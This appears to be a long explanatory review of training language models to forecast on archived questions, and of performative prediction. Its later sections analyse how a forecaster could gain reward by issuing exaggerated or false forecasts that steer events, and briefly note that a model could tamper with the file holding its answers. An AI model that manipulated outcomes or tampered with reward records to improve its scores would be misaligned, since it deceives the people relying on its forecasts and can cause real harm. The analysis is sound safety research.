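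Forecasting training also improved calibration on tasks unrelated to the future. Chandak and colleagues gave the model three standard tests without any news: SimpleQA (obscure facts), GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions) and MMLU-Pro (many academic subjects). On all three, the model's stated confidence matched its actual success rate better after the training. One practical use would be to replace any answer given with less than 10% confidence with "I do not know". The improvement is probably the best evidence that accuracy training teaches a model something general, in this case how to judge when its own answers are reliable.

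Forecasts of the distant future became somewhat more consistent. Nobody can yet score a forecast about 2028, but the probabilities a model gives to related questions can be checked for contradictions. For example, a model should not give a higher probability to two events both happening than to the first one happening. One measure of inconsistency is the guaranteed profit a bettor could make from such contradictions. The paper's main text reports reductions of 44% on this measure and 19% on a second, statistical one, but the table in its appendix gives 15% and 4%. The table's figures are safer to use because they agree with the results it lists for each type of contradiction.

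Training reduced contradictions involving "A and B" by 75% on the betting measure, but increased contradictions between an event and its opposite by 46%. A model makes the second kind of error if, for example, it puts the chance of an election before June at 60% and the chance of no election before June at 50%. The increase is odd because this check is so basic, and it suggests that the model did not learn to follow the laws of probability themselves. Consistency also doesn't guarantee accuracy, because perfectly consistent forecasts could all be wrong.

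Skill did not carry over well from one form of question to another. In a separate comparison, Chandak and colleagues trained three copies of the 8-billion-parameter model on 20,000 questions each: one on questions that required a named answer, one on yes-or-no questions, and one on an equal mix of the two. Training on named answers raised accuracy on new questions of that kind from 19.3% to 22.4%, but did not improve forecasts on Metaculus's yes-or-no questions. Training on yes-or-no questions improved the Metaculus forecasts but produced almost no gain on named answers, while training on the mix improved both.

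By contrast, the model in *Future-as-Label* learned from machine-written questions and improved on questions written by people. Both sets were yes-or-no questions, so models seem to handle new authors and subjects better than new forms of answer. The practical remedy is to train on many kinds of question, but the need for this variety weakens the hope that training on one narrow forecasting task would improve a model's judgement about everything.

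### Why training on fixed evidence levels off

Mantic kept training after its model reached 45.8 points, but the score stopped rising. Levy found a similar plateau with much smaller models, versions of Qwen 2.5 with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and attributed this to the evidence they received. The models trained on the 512 most heavily traded Polymarket markets, and a separate AI search system wrote a few paragraphs of background for each market.

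Levy's main experiment rewarded forecasts by comparing them with the market's current price instead of the eventual outcome, so it was not strictly archive training. Levy also tried training on resolved questions from Metaculus and Manifold, another forecasting site, and let the models read old versions of Wikipedia articles. These models ended up answering 50% to every question, which Levy blamed on the noise in single outcomes. In a note added in October 2026, Levy regretted using standard GRPO, which divides by the spread of rewards, and accepted that this weakens the negative result.

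All three model sizes improved a great deal with market prices as the target. The next table shows the expected log score if the market prices were the true probabilities, and higher is better.

| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | −1.66 | −0.42 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion parameters | −0.98 | −0.31 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion parameters | −1.00 | −0.41 |
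| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (for comparison) | −0.62 | (not trained) |

After training, even the smallest Qwen model outperformed Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a far larger general model, but the larger Qwen models had no clear advantage over the smallest. Levy concluded that the background summaries were now limiting the models' accuracy. For example, one question asked whether a ceasefire between Israel and Iran would break by 11 July 2025. The summary wrongly stated that strikes on the day of the ceasefire had already settled the question, and the trained model answered 100% when the market price was below 1%.

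Training can improve forecasts only up to a limit, because even the ideal forecast has an expected Brier penalty of q(1 − q), where q is the probability of the event given the available information. Suppose a news summary leaves an event at 50%, and one further document would move the probability to either 90% or 10%, with equal chances. The lowest possible expected penalty is 0.25 for a forecaster who has read only the summary, and 0.09 for one who has also read the document. Training can teach a model to make full use of the summary, but it cannot supply the missing document. If a small model already makes full use of the summary, a larger one cannot score better on average.

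Other results fit this explanation. When Mantic removed both the prepared research and the tools for describing scenarios, training added only 3 points instead of 7, and the model never reached the starting score of the version that had both. Because Mantic removed the two together, the result does not show how much the research alone contributed. When Levy supplied longer summaries, Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved much more than the small trained models, as one would expect if a lack of information had been limiting the more capable model.

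In tests by Chandak and colleagues, adding news passages improved accuracy by 9% to 18% across different models, but the benefit levelled off at about five passages for both an 8-billion-parameter model and gpt-oss-120b. A sixth passage on the same topic may well repeat the first five. To improve further, a forecaster would probably have to work out which fact was missing and search for it.

Levy's own evidence for a bottleneck is only suggestive. Each model size had only two runs, and the 7-billion-parameter model produced both the best and the worst result. The score also has a ceiling below zero. A model that copied the market exactly would score −0.33 if every price stood at 10%, so the trained models may have been closer to the maximum than they appear. A plateau can also reflect a shortage of questions. Chandak and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on larger and larger parts of their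 dataset, with the same kind of evidence throughout, and it kept improving. Both limits are probably real, and which one a model reaches first depends on the experiment.

### How AI forecasters compare with people in late 2026

On ordinary forecasting questions, the best AI systems now do about as well as the best people. The most direct comparison is FutureEval, a Metaculus contest in which AI systems (bots) and professional forecasters answer the same questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question. If the teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 94% of the time (two-sided p = 0.935). The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026.

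The professionals still did better individually. Four of the ten beat every bot, and as a group they took six of the top ten places, down from nine the season before. Most bots were much weaker than the leaders, and a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points.

ForecastBench, a benchmark from the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier tournaments. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The one-sided p-value was 0.41 for the leading system, from the company Cassi AI, and between 0.14 and 0.16 for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. Failing to detect a difference does not show that none exists. A more serious problem is that the institute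 last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has to estimate statistically how they would do on newer questions. It planned to collect new predictions in autumn 2026.

Good Judgment, which has a stake in the matter because it sells superforecasters' predictions, rejects the claim of parity. Its *Not So Fast* objects that some questions meant to test judgement about unique events, such as whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup, can be answered from databases. The company also suspects that the leading systems may be repackaging market prices. This second objection is more serious, because a system that copies market prices can match good forecasters without forecasting anything. FutureEval's result is harder to dismiss, because professionals answered the same questions in the same season.

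Results from the Metaculus Cup, a tournament open to people and bots, support the same conclusion. A bot from the company Preseen came third in spring 2026, and on 20 August bots held first place and five of the top ten places in the unfinished summer tournament. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports these standings but compares them to results from exhibition matches rather than strict head-to-head contests. This caution is somewhat more credible because de Neufville works with Preseen and so has a reason to favor the bots.

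These contests mostly cover questions about whether something will happen. Conditional forecasts, which say what will happen if someone takes a given action, are more useful for decisions. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander 2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year earlier that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, and that experts there believed in November 2026 that the systems still trailed the best superforecasters. Forecasts of progress in AI itself have also been weak. In summer 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems, famous open problems in mathematics, by the end of the year, and AI has since solved one.

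### Forecasting training and forecasting tools

Most of this success does not come from training on forecasts. Alexander (2026) explains in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that an AI superforecaster is usually a general model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, inside a scaffold, a program that uses prompts and tools to guide the model through a long research process. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for current information and combines forecasts from several models. Mantic beat most of the professional forecasters in the autumn 2025 Metaculus Cup and, according to Thinking Machines, did so without any fine-tuning (further training of a model for the task).

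Metaculus' *FutureEval* estimates that a good scaffold is worth about nine months of progress in the underlying models, but only if the model inside it is at the frontier. In November 2026, Alexander estimated that general models were only about six months behind the specialised forecasting systems. Much of the rise in tournament scores therefore probably comes from general progress in AI.

The two approaches are starting to overlap. Torchcast, whose entries led ForecastBench's preliminary ranking in July, told the Forecasting Research Institute that it combines models it has trained itself with commercial ones. Its ranking does not show how much the training contributes, whereas the archive experiments measured the same model before and after training.

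The safety argument depends on distinguishing a general model in a scaffold from a system rewarded only for accurate forecasts. The general model has usually been through reinforcement learning on human feedback, coding and long tasks with tools, so its success does not show what the other kind of system could achieve. Experiments that train models on questions whose answers are already known come closer to testing that, but their results are more modest. The training brought open models up to the level of the general models of the time. In the one experiment that scored both a trained model and a market against real outcomes, the market was clearly more accurate.

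## Why known answers give no reason to change the world

Suppose a developer asks the company's forecasting model about last year's fourth-quarter sales and hides all later news. The company published the figure months ago, so the model's answer can't change what customers bought, and only a better forecast can earn a better score. This is the central argument for the safety of archive training. Writing it as a formula shows which assumption it depends on.

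### The accuracy term and the influence term

Let x be a question with its evidence, and let π_θ(p | x) be the probability that a model with parameters θ ends its rollout with the forecast p. The score S(p, y) depends on the forecast and on the outcome y, coded 1 or 0. For an archived question, training tries to maximise

J_archive(θ) = E[S(p, y)], with p drawn from π_θ(· | x) and y already fixed

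The policy gradient, which is the direction in which training moves the parameters, is

∇J_archive = E[S(p, y) ∇ log π_θ(p | x)]

The factor ∇ log π_θ(p | x) is the change in the parameters that makes the forecast p more likely. Training therefore raises the probability of each sampled forecast in proportion to its score. The outcome y is a number stored in a file, and nothing the model writes can change it.

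Because the scoring rule is proper, one rollout can beat another on average only by giving a more accurate forecast.

Now suppose people see the forecast and react to it, so that the probability of the event becomes f(p). The objective becomes

J_general(θ) = E[S(p, y)], with p drawn from π_θ(· | x) and y then equal to 1 with probability f(p)

The training program could stay the same, line for line, but its updates would have a new component. Let q̄ be the average of f(p) over the forecasts the model currently makes, and let S(p, q̄) be the expected score of p if the event had probability q̄ whatever the model said. The gradient is then

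∇J_general = E[S(p, q̄) ∇ log π_θ(p | x)] + E[(f(p) − q̄)(S(p, 1) − S(p, 0)) ∇ log π_θ(p | x)]

The accuracy term, before the plus sign, pulls forecasts towards q̄. The influence term, after it, has two factors: f(p) − q̄ is how much the forecast shifts the chance of the event, and S(p, 1) − S(p, 0) is how much better the forecast scores if the event happens. With the Brier reward, the second factor is 2p − 1, so a forecast above 50% gains reward by making the event more likely, and one below 50% gains reward by making it less likely. In archive training, f(p) equals q̄ for every p, so the influence term is zero.

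The same formula describes a model trained to raise sales. The model chooses an action instead of a forecast, and its reward is y, which equals 1 if sales rise. If no action could affect sales, every action would have the same expected reward, so the accuracy term contributes nothing and only the influence term remains. Training to win at chess works the same way, with y equal to 1 for a win.

| Training task | Accuracy term | Influence term |
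|---|---|---|
| Forecasting past sales | Present | Zero |
| Forecasting future sales and publishing the forecast first | Present | Present if the forecast affects sales |
| Raising sales, or winning a game | Zero | The whole gradient |

Izzo, Ying and Zou (2021), in *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model*, split the gradient similarly for predictive models in general. In one of their examples, a bank charges customers more when it thinks they may default, which makes default more likely. Izzo and colleagues wanted the influence term because they were looking for the model with the lowest loss after customers had reacted. They had to design an algorithm to estimate it because earlier methods treated each new batch of data as given. *Adaptive Gradient-Based Methods for a Broader Class of Optimization Problems* (2026) also estimates the two parts separately.

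Reinforcement learning on forecasts can pick up the influence term without any such special algorithm. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) compares two ways of training a forecaster whose forecasts affect events. If developers differentiate the score with respect to the forecast while holding the observed outcome fixed, the average update contains only the accuracy term, even though the forecast did affect the outcome. A policy gradient tries forecasts and reinforces those that score well, so it also reinforces any gain from influence.

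Forecasting models learn by policy gradient, which reinforces outputs that raise the reward, even if they do so by changing the outcome. Training on past questions therefore gives a model no reason to influence events only because the outcomes in the data are already fixed. If its forecasts could affect the outcomes, the same algorithm could reward it for influencing them.

Protection that comes from the data still holds when the training method changes. Oesterheld and colleagues warn that developers who choose between learning methods by their total score can unintentionally favour models that influence events, even if each method excludes that influence from its own updates. With archived outcomes, no method or version of the model can score better by changing events. Even the faulty division by the spread of rewards, which pushes forecasts towards 0 and 1, gives a model no reason to make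 those forecasts come true.

### One decision for each question

In a contextual bandit problem, a system sees a situation, makes one choice, receives a reward and moves on to an unrelated situation. An example is a website picking one of five headlines for each visitor. *RAPID* (Huang, Anupam and colleagues, 2025) describes reinforcement learning on mathematics and coding problems this way. The prompt is the situation, the model's entire response is the choice, and a check of the answer gives the reward.

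After a model in archive training forecasts last year's sales, its next question comes from the same list whatever it answered, so it can't accept a poor score now to get easier questions later. In chess, by contrast, a player may give up a piece to win the game twenty moves later, and a model that runs a business may cut prices this month to drive out a competitor.

A commenter on a 2019 forum post by the AI safety researcher Wei Dai showed that an unusual enough learning algorithm could still reward effects on later questions. The commenter's hypothetical algorithm scrambles the model's parameters after every failure and leaves them alone after every success. If run for long enough, it would tend to keep a model that secured its own future successes. Paul Christiano replied that most algorithms in use are known to optimise, at least roughly, the reward within each episode. The commenter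 later accepted that the argument did not apply to gradient descent. Even with the hypothetical algorithm, a forecast cannot secure future successes when the questions come from a fixed list of old ones.

A bandit problem involves only one decision, but it can still be unsafe because it can reward influence. The website's headline affects whether the visitor clicks, and a chatbot's answer affects the rating a person gives it. In archive training, the forecast has no effect on the outcome being scored. The developer can therefore calculate what any forecast between 0 and 1 would have earned, whereas the website's owner cannot tell whether the visitor would have clicked on another headline.

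Treating a rollout as one decision also ignores some of its structure. The model writes hundreds of tokens before the final probability, and early ones shape later ones. Training can reward a model for starting with how often similar companies have raised their sales, because this leads to a more accurate probability. This is a kind of planning, but on archived questions it increases the reward only by improving the forecast.

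### How close this is to pretraining

Pretraining has no influence term either, because the documents already exist. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that its usual loss is the negative log score on the next token. *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning*, a forum essay, calls this kind of training "postdiction", because the model guesses something that has already happened but that it has not yet seen. The next word in GPT-3's training text was probably written years before the training, so the answer was "locked in" and there was nothing to gain by manipulating the world. Archive training is also postdiction, although its questions use the future tense. According to *Performative Prediction* (2023), standard supervised learning differs from cases in which predictions change what they predict because its data come from a fixed distribution, external to the prediction problem.

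Pretraining on the answer to an archived question would reward a forecast exactly as the log score does if the model had to answer with the single token "yes" or "no", without reasoning first, and developers read its forecast from the probability it gave to "yes". In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel and colleagues likewise note that their reward amounts, on average, to maximising the likelihood of what happened given the evidence. But they add that the learning problem still differs because their model is trained on reasoning it samples itself.

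In pretraining, the model predicts each token in a document from the text before it. In archive training, it writes its own reasoning and continues from that, and no step compares the reasoning with human writing. Training reinforces any habit of thought that improves scores, whether that is a sensible check for missing evidence, a private shorthand or a knack for spotting leakage. Archive training therefore pushes the model less towards human ways of thinking than pretraining does, even though the incentive to be accurate is the same.

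Developers read a pretrained network's probabilities off its output, and the network does not choose them. A forecasting model instead writes "0.7" as it might write any other answer, and training makes it more likely to write numbers that earned high reward. On archived questions, its honest estimate earns the most reward on average. But the model has learned to choose a number, and it could choose one for reasons other than accuracy.

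Learning by trial and error also lacks a safeguard that *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning* attributes to backpropagation, the method pretraining uses to calculate its updates. The essay's example is Rowhammer, an attack in which a program reads some memory cells so rapidly that it flips bits in neighbouring ones. If a network's calculations happened to alter the stored answer this way, backpropagation would be as likely to drop the trick as to keep it, because it differentiates only the network's intended operations. Trial and error would reinforce the trick if it produced a high score.

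A model cannot change last year's sales, but it may be able to change the file that records them. This danger seems remote for a model that can only write text, but it deserves more attention when a model can run code.

Finally, pretraining starts from random parameters, whereas forecasting training usually starts from a model that has already been trained. In their 2025 study, Turtel and colleagues began with a model that its developers had tuned on 800,000 samples from DeepSeek-R1, which had itself learned to reason through reinforcement learning. Archive training adds no reward for influencing events, but it also doesn't remove a preference the model already has unless that preference makes its forecasts of past events worse.

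### The argument from credit assignment

Credit assignment means deciding which behaviour a reward should strengthen. Some supporters of forecasting training think careful credit assignment is enough to prevent self-fulfilling forecasts. If people act on a forecast and then train the model on the result, training rewards a forecast that caused its own success. This cannot happen if training uses the forecast before anyone acts on it.

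Training on archived data meets this condition automatically, because nobody can change last year's sales. To meet it for future events, developers would have to keep the forecasts secret until the outcomes are known.

Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, states the condition more precisely. The model must have no causal influence on the process that produces the correct answers. People may look at the question when they settle the answer, but the model's output must stay isolated until a program computes the score.

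*Future-as-Label* meets this condition because Turtel and colleagues generated all the questions and answers before training began, and the language model that settled the answers never saw a forecast. They note that the answering model's mistakes add noise but give the forecaster no way to affect its own reward. If the mistakes followed a pattern, the forecaster could learn to predict the wrong answers, which would make it less accurate, but it would still gain nothing by changing them.

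The condition concerns only the forecasts being trained, so it still holds if other people's forecasts affected the events in the archive. An old question may be about a bank run that began after newspapers predicted one. A good forecaster should learn that such predictions can frighten depositors, and training will reward it for knowing this but not for frightening anyone. Bengio and colleagues defend their own design on the same grounds, arguing that attempts to manipulate future data earn no reward while training uses a fixed dataset.

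Labels such as "online" don't reliably indicate whether the condition holds. Turtel and colleagues call their 2025 training "strictly online" because the model trained on each question once, in chronological order. But they had already collected the outcomes, so it was still archive training.

Critics reply that a superintelligent model could work out from first principles that some predictions are self-fulfilling, even if it had never seen one in training. In one scenario, a model is asked to complete a text and reasons that a hostile AI may have filled the world with completions designed to corrupt any model that produces them. It judges these completions the most likely, produces one and is corrupted. Supporters find this far-fetched and would gladly accept this risk in place of the more familiar dangers of training agents.

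The supporters seem right about the comparison, but there is a gap, as the reply points out. Forecasting well includes knowing that a forecast can fulfil itself, so archive training cannot prevent a capable model from learning this. But it does not reward the model for using that knowledge to make its own forecasts come true.

The derivation therefore shows that on questions whose answers the model can't affect, no update from the reward signal favours a forecast because of its effect on the world, however capable the model is. It doesn't show what the trained model will aim at when its forecasts do have effects.

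In the discussion below the post, Dai came to see that a model whose goal is to make its forecast match the answer could also achieve this by changing the answer, if it ever had the chance. Dai concluded that developers would need a model that minimises its error while "pretending that it has no causal influence" on the answer, and thought this was a rather unnatural kind of agent for training to produce.

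## What accuracy rewards when a forecast affects the outcome

If a company's distributors read a forecast of next quarter's sales, the forecast may affect those sales, and the forecaster's score then depends partly on how the distributors react. Even under a proper scoring rule, a forecaster can score higher by giving up some accuracy to make the outcome easier to predict.

### Performative forecasts and fixed points

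A performative forecast changes the probability of the event it is about. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) traces the word "performative" to the philosophy of language, where "I apologize" is a performative utterance because you apologize by saying it.

Some performative forecasts are self-fulfilling. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives the example of a hospital model that estimates a patient's chance of dying. If the estimate is high, doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient dies. Other forecasts are self-defeating. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) describes a forecast of rising Covid-19 cases that leads a government to impose social distancing, which prevents many of those cases.

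If f(p) is again the event's probability after people react to the forecast p, a fixed point is a forecast for which p = f(p), so it is still accurate after the reaction. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasting was impossible, because any forecast with enough authority would change the economy. As *Performative Prediction* recounts, Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon replied in 1954 that a fixed point always exists if f is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the probability jump. For a single probability, this is because the curve y = f(p) starts at or above 0 when p = 0 and ends at or below 1 when p = 1, so it must meet the line y = p somewhere.

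If f does jump, there may be no fixed point. In a simplified version of the Covid example, the government acts whenever the forecast chance of many cases is above 50%, and its action always works. Any forecast above 50% then makes the actual chance 0%, and any other forecast leaves it at 100%, so no forecast can be correct.

There can also be several fixed points. Oesterheld and colleagues imagine a newspaper that publishes an AI's forecast of whether a bank will suffer a run, which readers use to decide whether to withdraw their money. With the response function they chose, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all fixed points. A forecast of 10% reassures depositors and one of 90% alarms them, but either would be honest, so requiring honesty does not determine how likely a run becomes.

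### How a false forecast can earn the best score

Suppose that publishing p makes the event's probability

f(p) = 0.4 + 0.4p

The event might be a rise in a company's sales, which an optimistic forecast could make more likely by encouraging distributors to order more. If the forecast is p, the chance of the event is 0.4 + 0.4p, so raising the forecast by 10 percentage points raises the chance by 4. The only fixed point, where the forecast equals the resulting chance, is p = 2/3.

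The expected Brier penalty has the same form as before, with f (short for f(p)) in place of the fixed probability q:

f(1 − p)² + (1 − f)p² = (p − f)² + f(1 − f)

The term (p − f)² measures inaccuracy, and f(1 − f) measures unpredictability, which is 0.25 for an event with a 50% chance and zero for one whose outcome is certain. Unlike in the earlier proof, the forecast here changes both terms.

| Forecast p | Resulting probability f(p) | Inaccuracy (p − f)² | Unpredictability f(1 − f) | Expected penalty |
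|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.400 | 0.160 | 0.240 | 0.400 |
| 0.5 | 0.600 | 0.010 | 0.240 | 0.250 |
| 2/3 (honest) | 0.667 | 0 | 0.222 | 0.222 |
| 0.8 | 0.720 | 0.006 | 0.202 | 0.208 |
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.040 | 0.160 | 0.200 |

The honest forecast has no inaccuracy, but its penalty is 0.222 because the event remains quite uncertain. A forecast of 100% makes the event 80% likely. This adds 0.040 of inaccuracy but removes 0.062 of unpredictability, so the penalty falls to 0.200. No other forecast does better, since the penalty simplifies to 0.2 + 0.2(1 − p)², where p is the forecast. The best-scoring forecast is therefore false, because the event still fails to happen one time in five. It also makes the event 13 percentage points more likely than the honest forecast does.

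Even a slight exaggeration from the fixed point improves the expected score. Adding one percentage point to the honest forecast raises inaccuracy by only 0.00004, because inaccuracy depends on the square of a small error. It lowers unpredictability by about 0.0013, because unpredictability changes roughly in proportion to the exaggeration. At the fixed point, the accuracy term of the training gradient is therefore zero, but the influence term is not. The two terms balance only at p = 1. A forecaster that maximises its expected score will therefore choose p = 1, although not every training method produces such a forecaster.

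The log score makes the exaggeration less extreme, because a forecast of 100% would receive an infinite penalty if the event didn't happen. In this example, the best forecast under the log score is about 82%, which gives the event a 73% chance. The forecast still overstates the event's chance, and still raises it.

### Why the incentive favours predictability

The forecaster in the example gains when sales become more likely to rise only because a rise was already more likely than not. Suppose conditions are worse and f(p) = 0.2 + 0.4p. The fixed point is now 1/3, and the best-scoring forecast is 0, which cuts the chance of a rise to 20%. The scoring rule now rewards the forecaster for discouraging distributors. In both cases it rewards making the result more certain.

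In the bank example, honest forecasts of 10% and 90% both have an expected Brier penalty of 0.09, so the score does not favour a bank that will probably survive over one that will probably fail. A dishonest forecaster can do better by announcing that a run is certain, which makes a run 94.6% likely and gives an expected penalty of 0.054. The best reassuring forecast, about 3%, has an expected penalty of 0.078. This result depends on the particular numbers in the response function, and with different numbers, reassurance could score better.

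In the Covid example, a forecast of 50% leads to many cases and a penalty of 0.250, while a forecast of 51% leads to few cases and a penalty of 0.260. The scoring rule therefore favours the forecast that leads to an epidemic, because the one-point difference between the forecasts affects the score and the harm does not. An incentive towards predictability is not an incentive to do harm, but it gives no protection against harm when the harmful outcome is easier to forecast.

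In AI safety, this worry is best known from Abram Demski's short story "The Parable of Predict-O-Matic", published in October 2019. Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke had already discussed the problem in 2017, in work on AI systems that only answer questions. In the story, a company is building a machine to predict almost anything. An employee realises that people will believe the predictions and act on them, so a prediction that the stock market will rise could make it rise. If several predictions would each come true once announced, the machine's choice between them will help decide the future. The story explores how the machine might come to steer events even if it only minimises its prediction error. It draws a comparison with a prediction market, where a trader can bet on an event and then bring it about.

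The parable is a thought experiment, and readers disputed whether a machine trained in the ordinary way would behave like this. It showed that a system can meet a goal as harmless-sounding as low prediction error by changing the world. The worked example confirms this for a forecaster that knows its influence and maximises its score. The fear that a very capable predictor would simplify the whole world to make it easier to forecast is conjecture, because the predictor would also have to care about its scores on many future questions and have the power to affect them.

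### How general the problem is

The log score reduced the exaggeration, but Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no strictly proper scoring rule fixes the problem in every case. They assume that the forecaster knows f and maximises its expected score. For any strictly proper rule and any probability strictly between 0 and 1, they construct a response function whose only fixed point is that probability, but for which another forecast scores better. The result holds even when the world dampens the forecast's influence, as in the sales example.

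These failures are not rare. If f is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, a best-scoring forecast strictly between 0 and 1 is almost never a fixed point, because the benefit from influence would have to be exactly zero there. In the sales example, this happens only if the fixed point is 50%, where a small change in the probability leaves f(1 − f) almost unchanged.

How large the error can be depends on how strongly the forecast influences the event. For the Brier score and a yes-or-no event, Oesterheld and colleagues show that the best-scoring forecast satisfies

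|p − f(p)| ≤ L × |p − 1/2|

where L is the steepest slope of f. In the sales example, L is 0.4 and the best forecast is 1, so the limit is 0.2, exactly the size of the error. The next table keeps the fixed point at 2/3 and varies the slope.

| Slope of f | Best-scoring forecast | Resulting probability | Penalty saved by exaggerating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 68.8% | 66.9% | 0.0003 |
| 0.2 | 72.2% | 67.8% | 0.0019 |
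| 0.3 | 79.2% | 70.4% | 0.0063 |
| 0.4 | 100% | 80.0% | 0.0222 |

Weak influence therefore distorts the forecast only slightly, and the reward for distorting it is very small. Doubling the slope from 0.2 to 0.4 makes that reward about twelve times as large.

There is a partial solution for yes-or-no questions if the developer knows an upper limit on the slope. Oesterheld and colleagues construct proper rules under which the best forecast is as close to honest as the developer likes. The stakes in these rules grow exponentially with the forecast, and they prove that the stakes must vary exponentially in any rule with this guarantee. With a slope of 0.4, keeping the error below 5 percentage points means penalising a small misreport about 4 times as heavily when the true probability is 2/3 as when it is 1/2. Keeping the error below 1 percentage point raises that ratio to almost 800. A model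 trained with such a rule might therefore learn very little about events near 50%. If there are several fixed points, these rules also favour either the highest or the lowest.

Even this partial solution fails for questions with three or more possible outcomes, which forecasters often face when choosing among several candidates or a range of sales figures. Every proper rule leaves some minimum error, and when the forecast's influence is weak, that error is at least proportional to the strength of the influence. Boeken and colleagues later found that making the forecast conditional on how people respond can ensure that a correct answer exists, but that ordinary proper rules still generally fail to reward it.

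To see how large the errors might be, Oesterheld and colleagues simulated forecasts over five outcomes under the Brier score. They generated 1,000 random response functions and found the best-scoring forecast for 948 of them; the other runs took too long. They measured error as the Euclidean distance between the forecast and the resulting probabilities. The average error was 0.100, about the error produced by moving 7 percentage points of probability from one outcome to another. In a quarter of cases, the error was above 0.138. On average, the best-scoring forecast was 0.152 away from the fixed point.

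These errors are large, but the simulated forecasts had more influence over events than most real forecasts do. The reported averages imply that the true probabilities moved about 56% as far as the forecast did in the direction where the world was most sensitive. The simulation shows that strong influence leads to large errors, but it was not designed to estimate how strong influence usually is.

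### Audits and track records

Human experts who misreport risk being caught. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, examined whether this risk would keep a forecaster honest. In the paper's drift model, an event has a starting probability, and the published forecast pulls the probability towards itself. The sales example is the case with a starting probability of 2/3 and a pull of 0.4. An audit may then fine the forecaster, and the expected fine grows as the forecast moves away from the starting probability.

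No fine, however large, makes the starting probability the best report unless that probability is 0%, 50% or 100%. The expected fine for a small exaggeration, like the expected penalty for inaccuracy, depends on the square of the exaggeration, so a small enough exaggeration still raises the expected score, even after the fine. Fines do shrink the exaggeration. If the expected fine in the sales example equals the squared distance from 2/3, the best forecast falls from 100% to 72.2%. A fine ten times as large lowers it to 67.3%.

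Chan also studied a reversion model, in which very confident forecasts make the outcome less certain. For example, supporters of an election candidate may stay at home if they read that victory is assured. The forecaster scores better by understating the candidate's chances, which keeps more supporters voting. If the starting probability is 80%, the best-scoring forecast under the Brier score, with no fine, is about 68%, and the candidate then has a 76% chance of winning.

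This example also makes manipulation harder to define. Chan counts any report other than the starting probability as manipulative, but reporting that probability, 80%, would cut the candidate's chances to 69% and make the forecast wrong. A forecast of about 73%, the fixed point, would be accurate, but announcing it would also change the election. If every forecast affects the result, a forecaster cannot avoid influence by being accurate. Chan acknowledges this difficulty and suggests the natural question is which influence would be most useful to the person asking.

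The paper's solution is to pay the forecaster a constant amount and rely entirely on the fine for misreporting. This works in the model because the forecaster can then gain only by avoiding the fine. But the auditor must already know something about the starting probability, which is what the forecast was supposed to reveal. It is also unclear how anyone would fine an algorithm.

Checking a forecaster's track record is easier, but it reveals only some kinds of influence. The forecaster in the sales example would soon look overconfident, because events it called certain would happen only 80% of the time. A forecaster that always gave the bank a 90% chance of a run would look perfectly calibrated, even though a forecast of 10% would have been just as well calibrated and much better for depositors.

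Perdomo (2025) proves in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that a forecaster can always learn to be well calibrated, however its forecasts affect events. The method may choose forecasts partly at random, so it works even when there is no fixed point. In the Covid example, a forecaster could toss a coin to choose between forecasts of 50% and 51%. Case numbers would be high half the time, so the forecasts would pass any calibration check too coarse to separate 50% from 51%. Yet readers would learn almost nothing from them about which outbreaks would grow. Perdomo shows more generally that calibrated forecasts of this kind can explain none of the variation in outcomes. Good calibration is therefore not evidence that a forecaster has left events alone.

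### How far AI forecasts already move events

Whether these incentives matter in practice depends on how much real forecasts influence events. *Performative Prediction* links the strength of that influence to the predictor's scale, reach and visibility. A traffic service with millions of users can fill a road by predicting that it will be clear, while the same prediction from a small competitor would barely affect traffic. Fybish and Susnjak note that feedback from predictions also varies by subject, being common in product recommendations and medical diagnosis but less so in weather forecasting.

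The survey *Performative Prediction* describes a randomised experiment on online search, run through a browser extension, in which consistently moving the top result down the page cut its clicks by as much as 66%. Using assumed figures for Google's share of a website's visitors, it estimates that Google could influence about 30% of the traffic to a competing shopping service. This is good evidence that a widely used predictive system can steer people, but the experiment changed the order of search results, and a published probability may affect readers much less.

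Much of the research on performative prediction concerns mechanisms and remedies more than the size of the effect. Fybish and Susnjak reviewed 84 works and used them to build a framework for rating how strongly a model might influence its surroundings and how serious the consequences would be. Their hospital examples show how a prediction can change an outcome. Kehrenberg and colleagues give another example, a navigation system that sends so many drivers to the fastest route that the route becomes congested. None of these examples provides an estimate of the slope of f for an AI forecast of a public event.

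AI forecasts already guide trading. In July 2026, Alexander reported that one forecasting company's founder said its AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, an exchange where people bet on events. Another founder claimed to be beating the stock market by 25%. Alexander believed both claims, though they come from the companies themselves. The practice is also spreading to ordinary investors. *Public brings AI trading agents to prediction markets with Kalshi tie-up* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that users of the investing app Public can now have AI agents trade on events directly or use prediction-market data as a signal for the rest of their portfolios.

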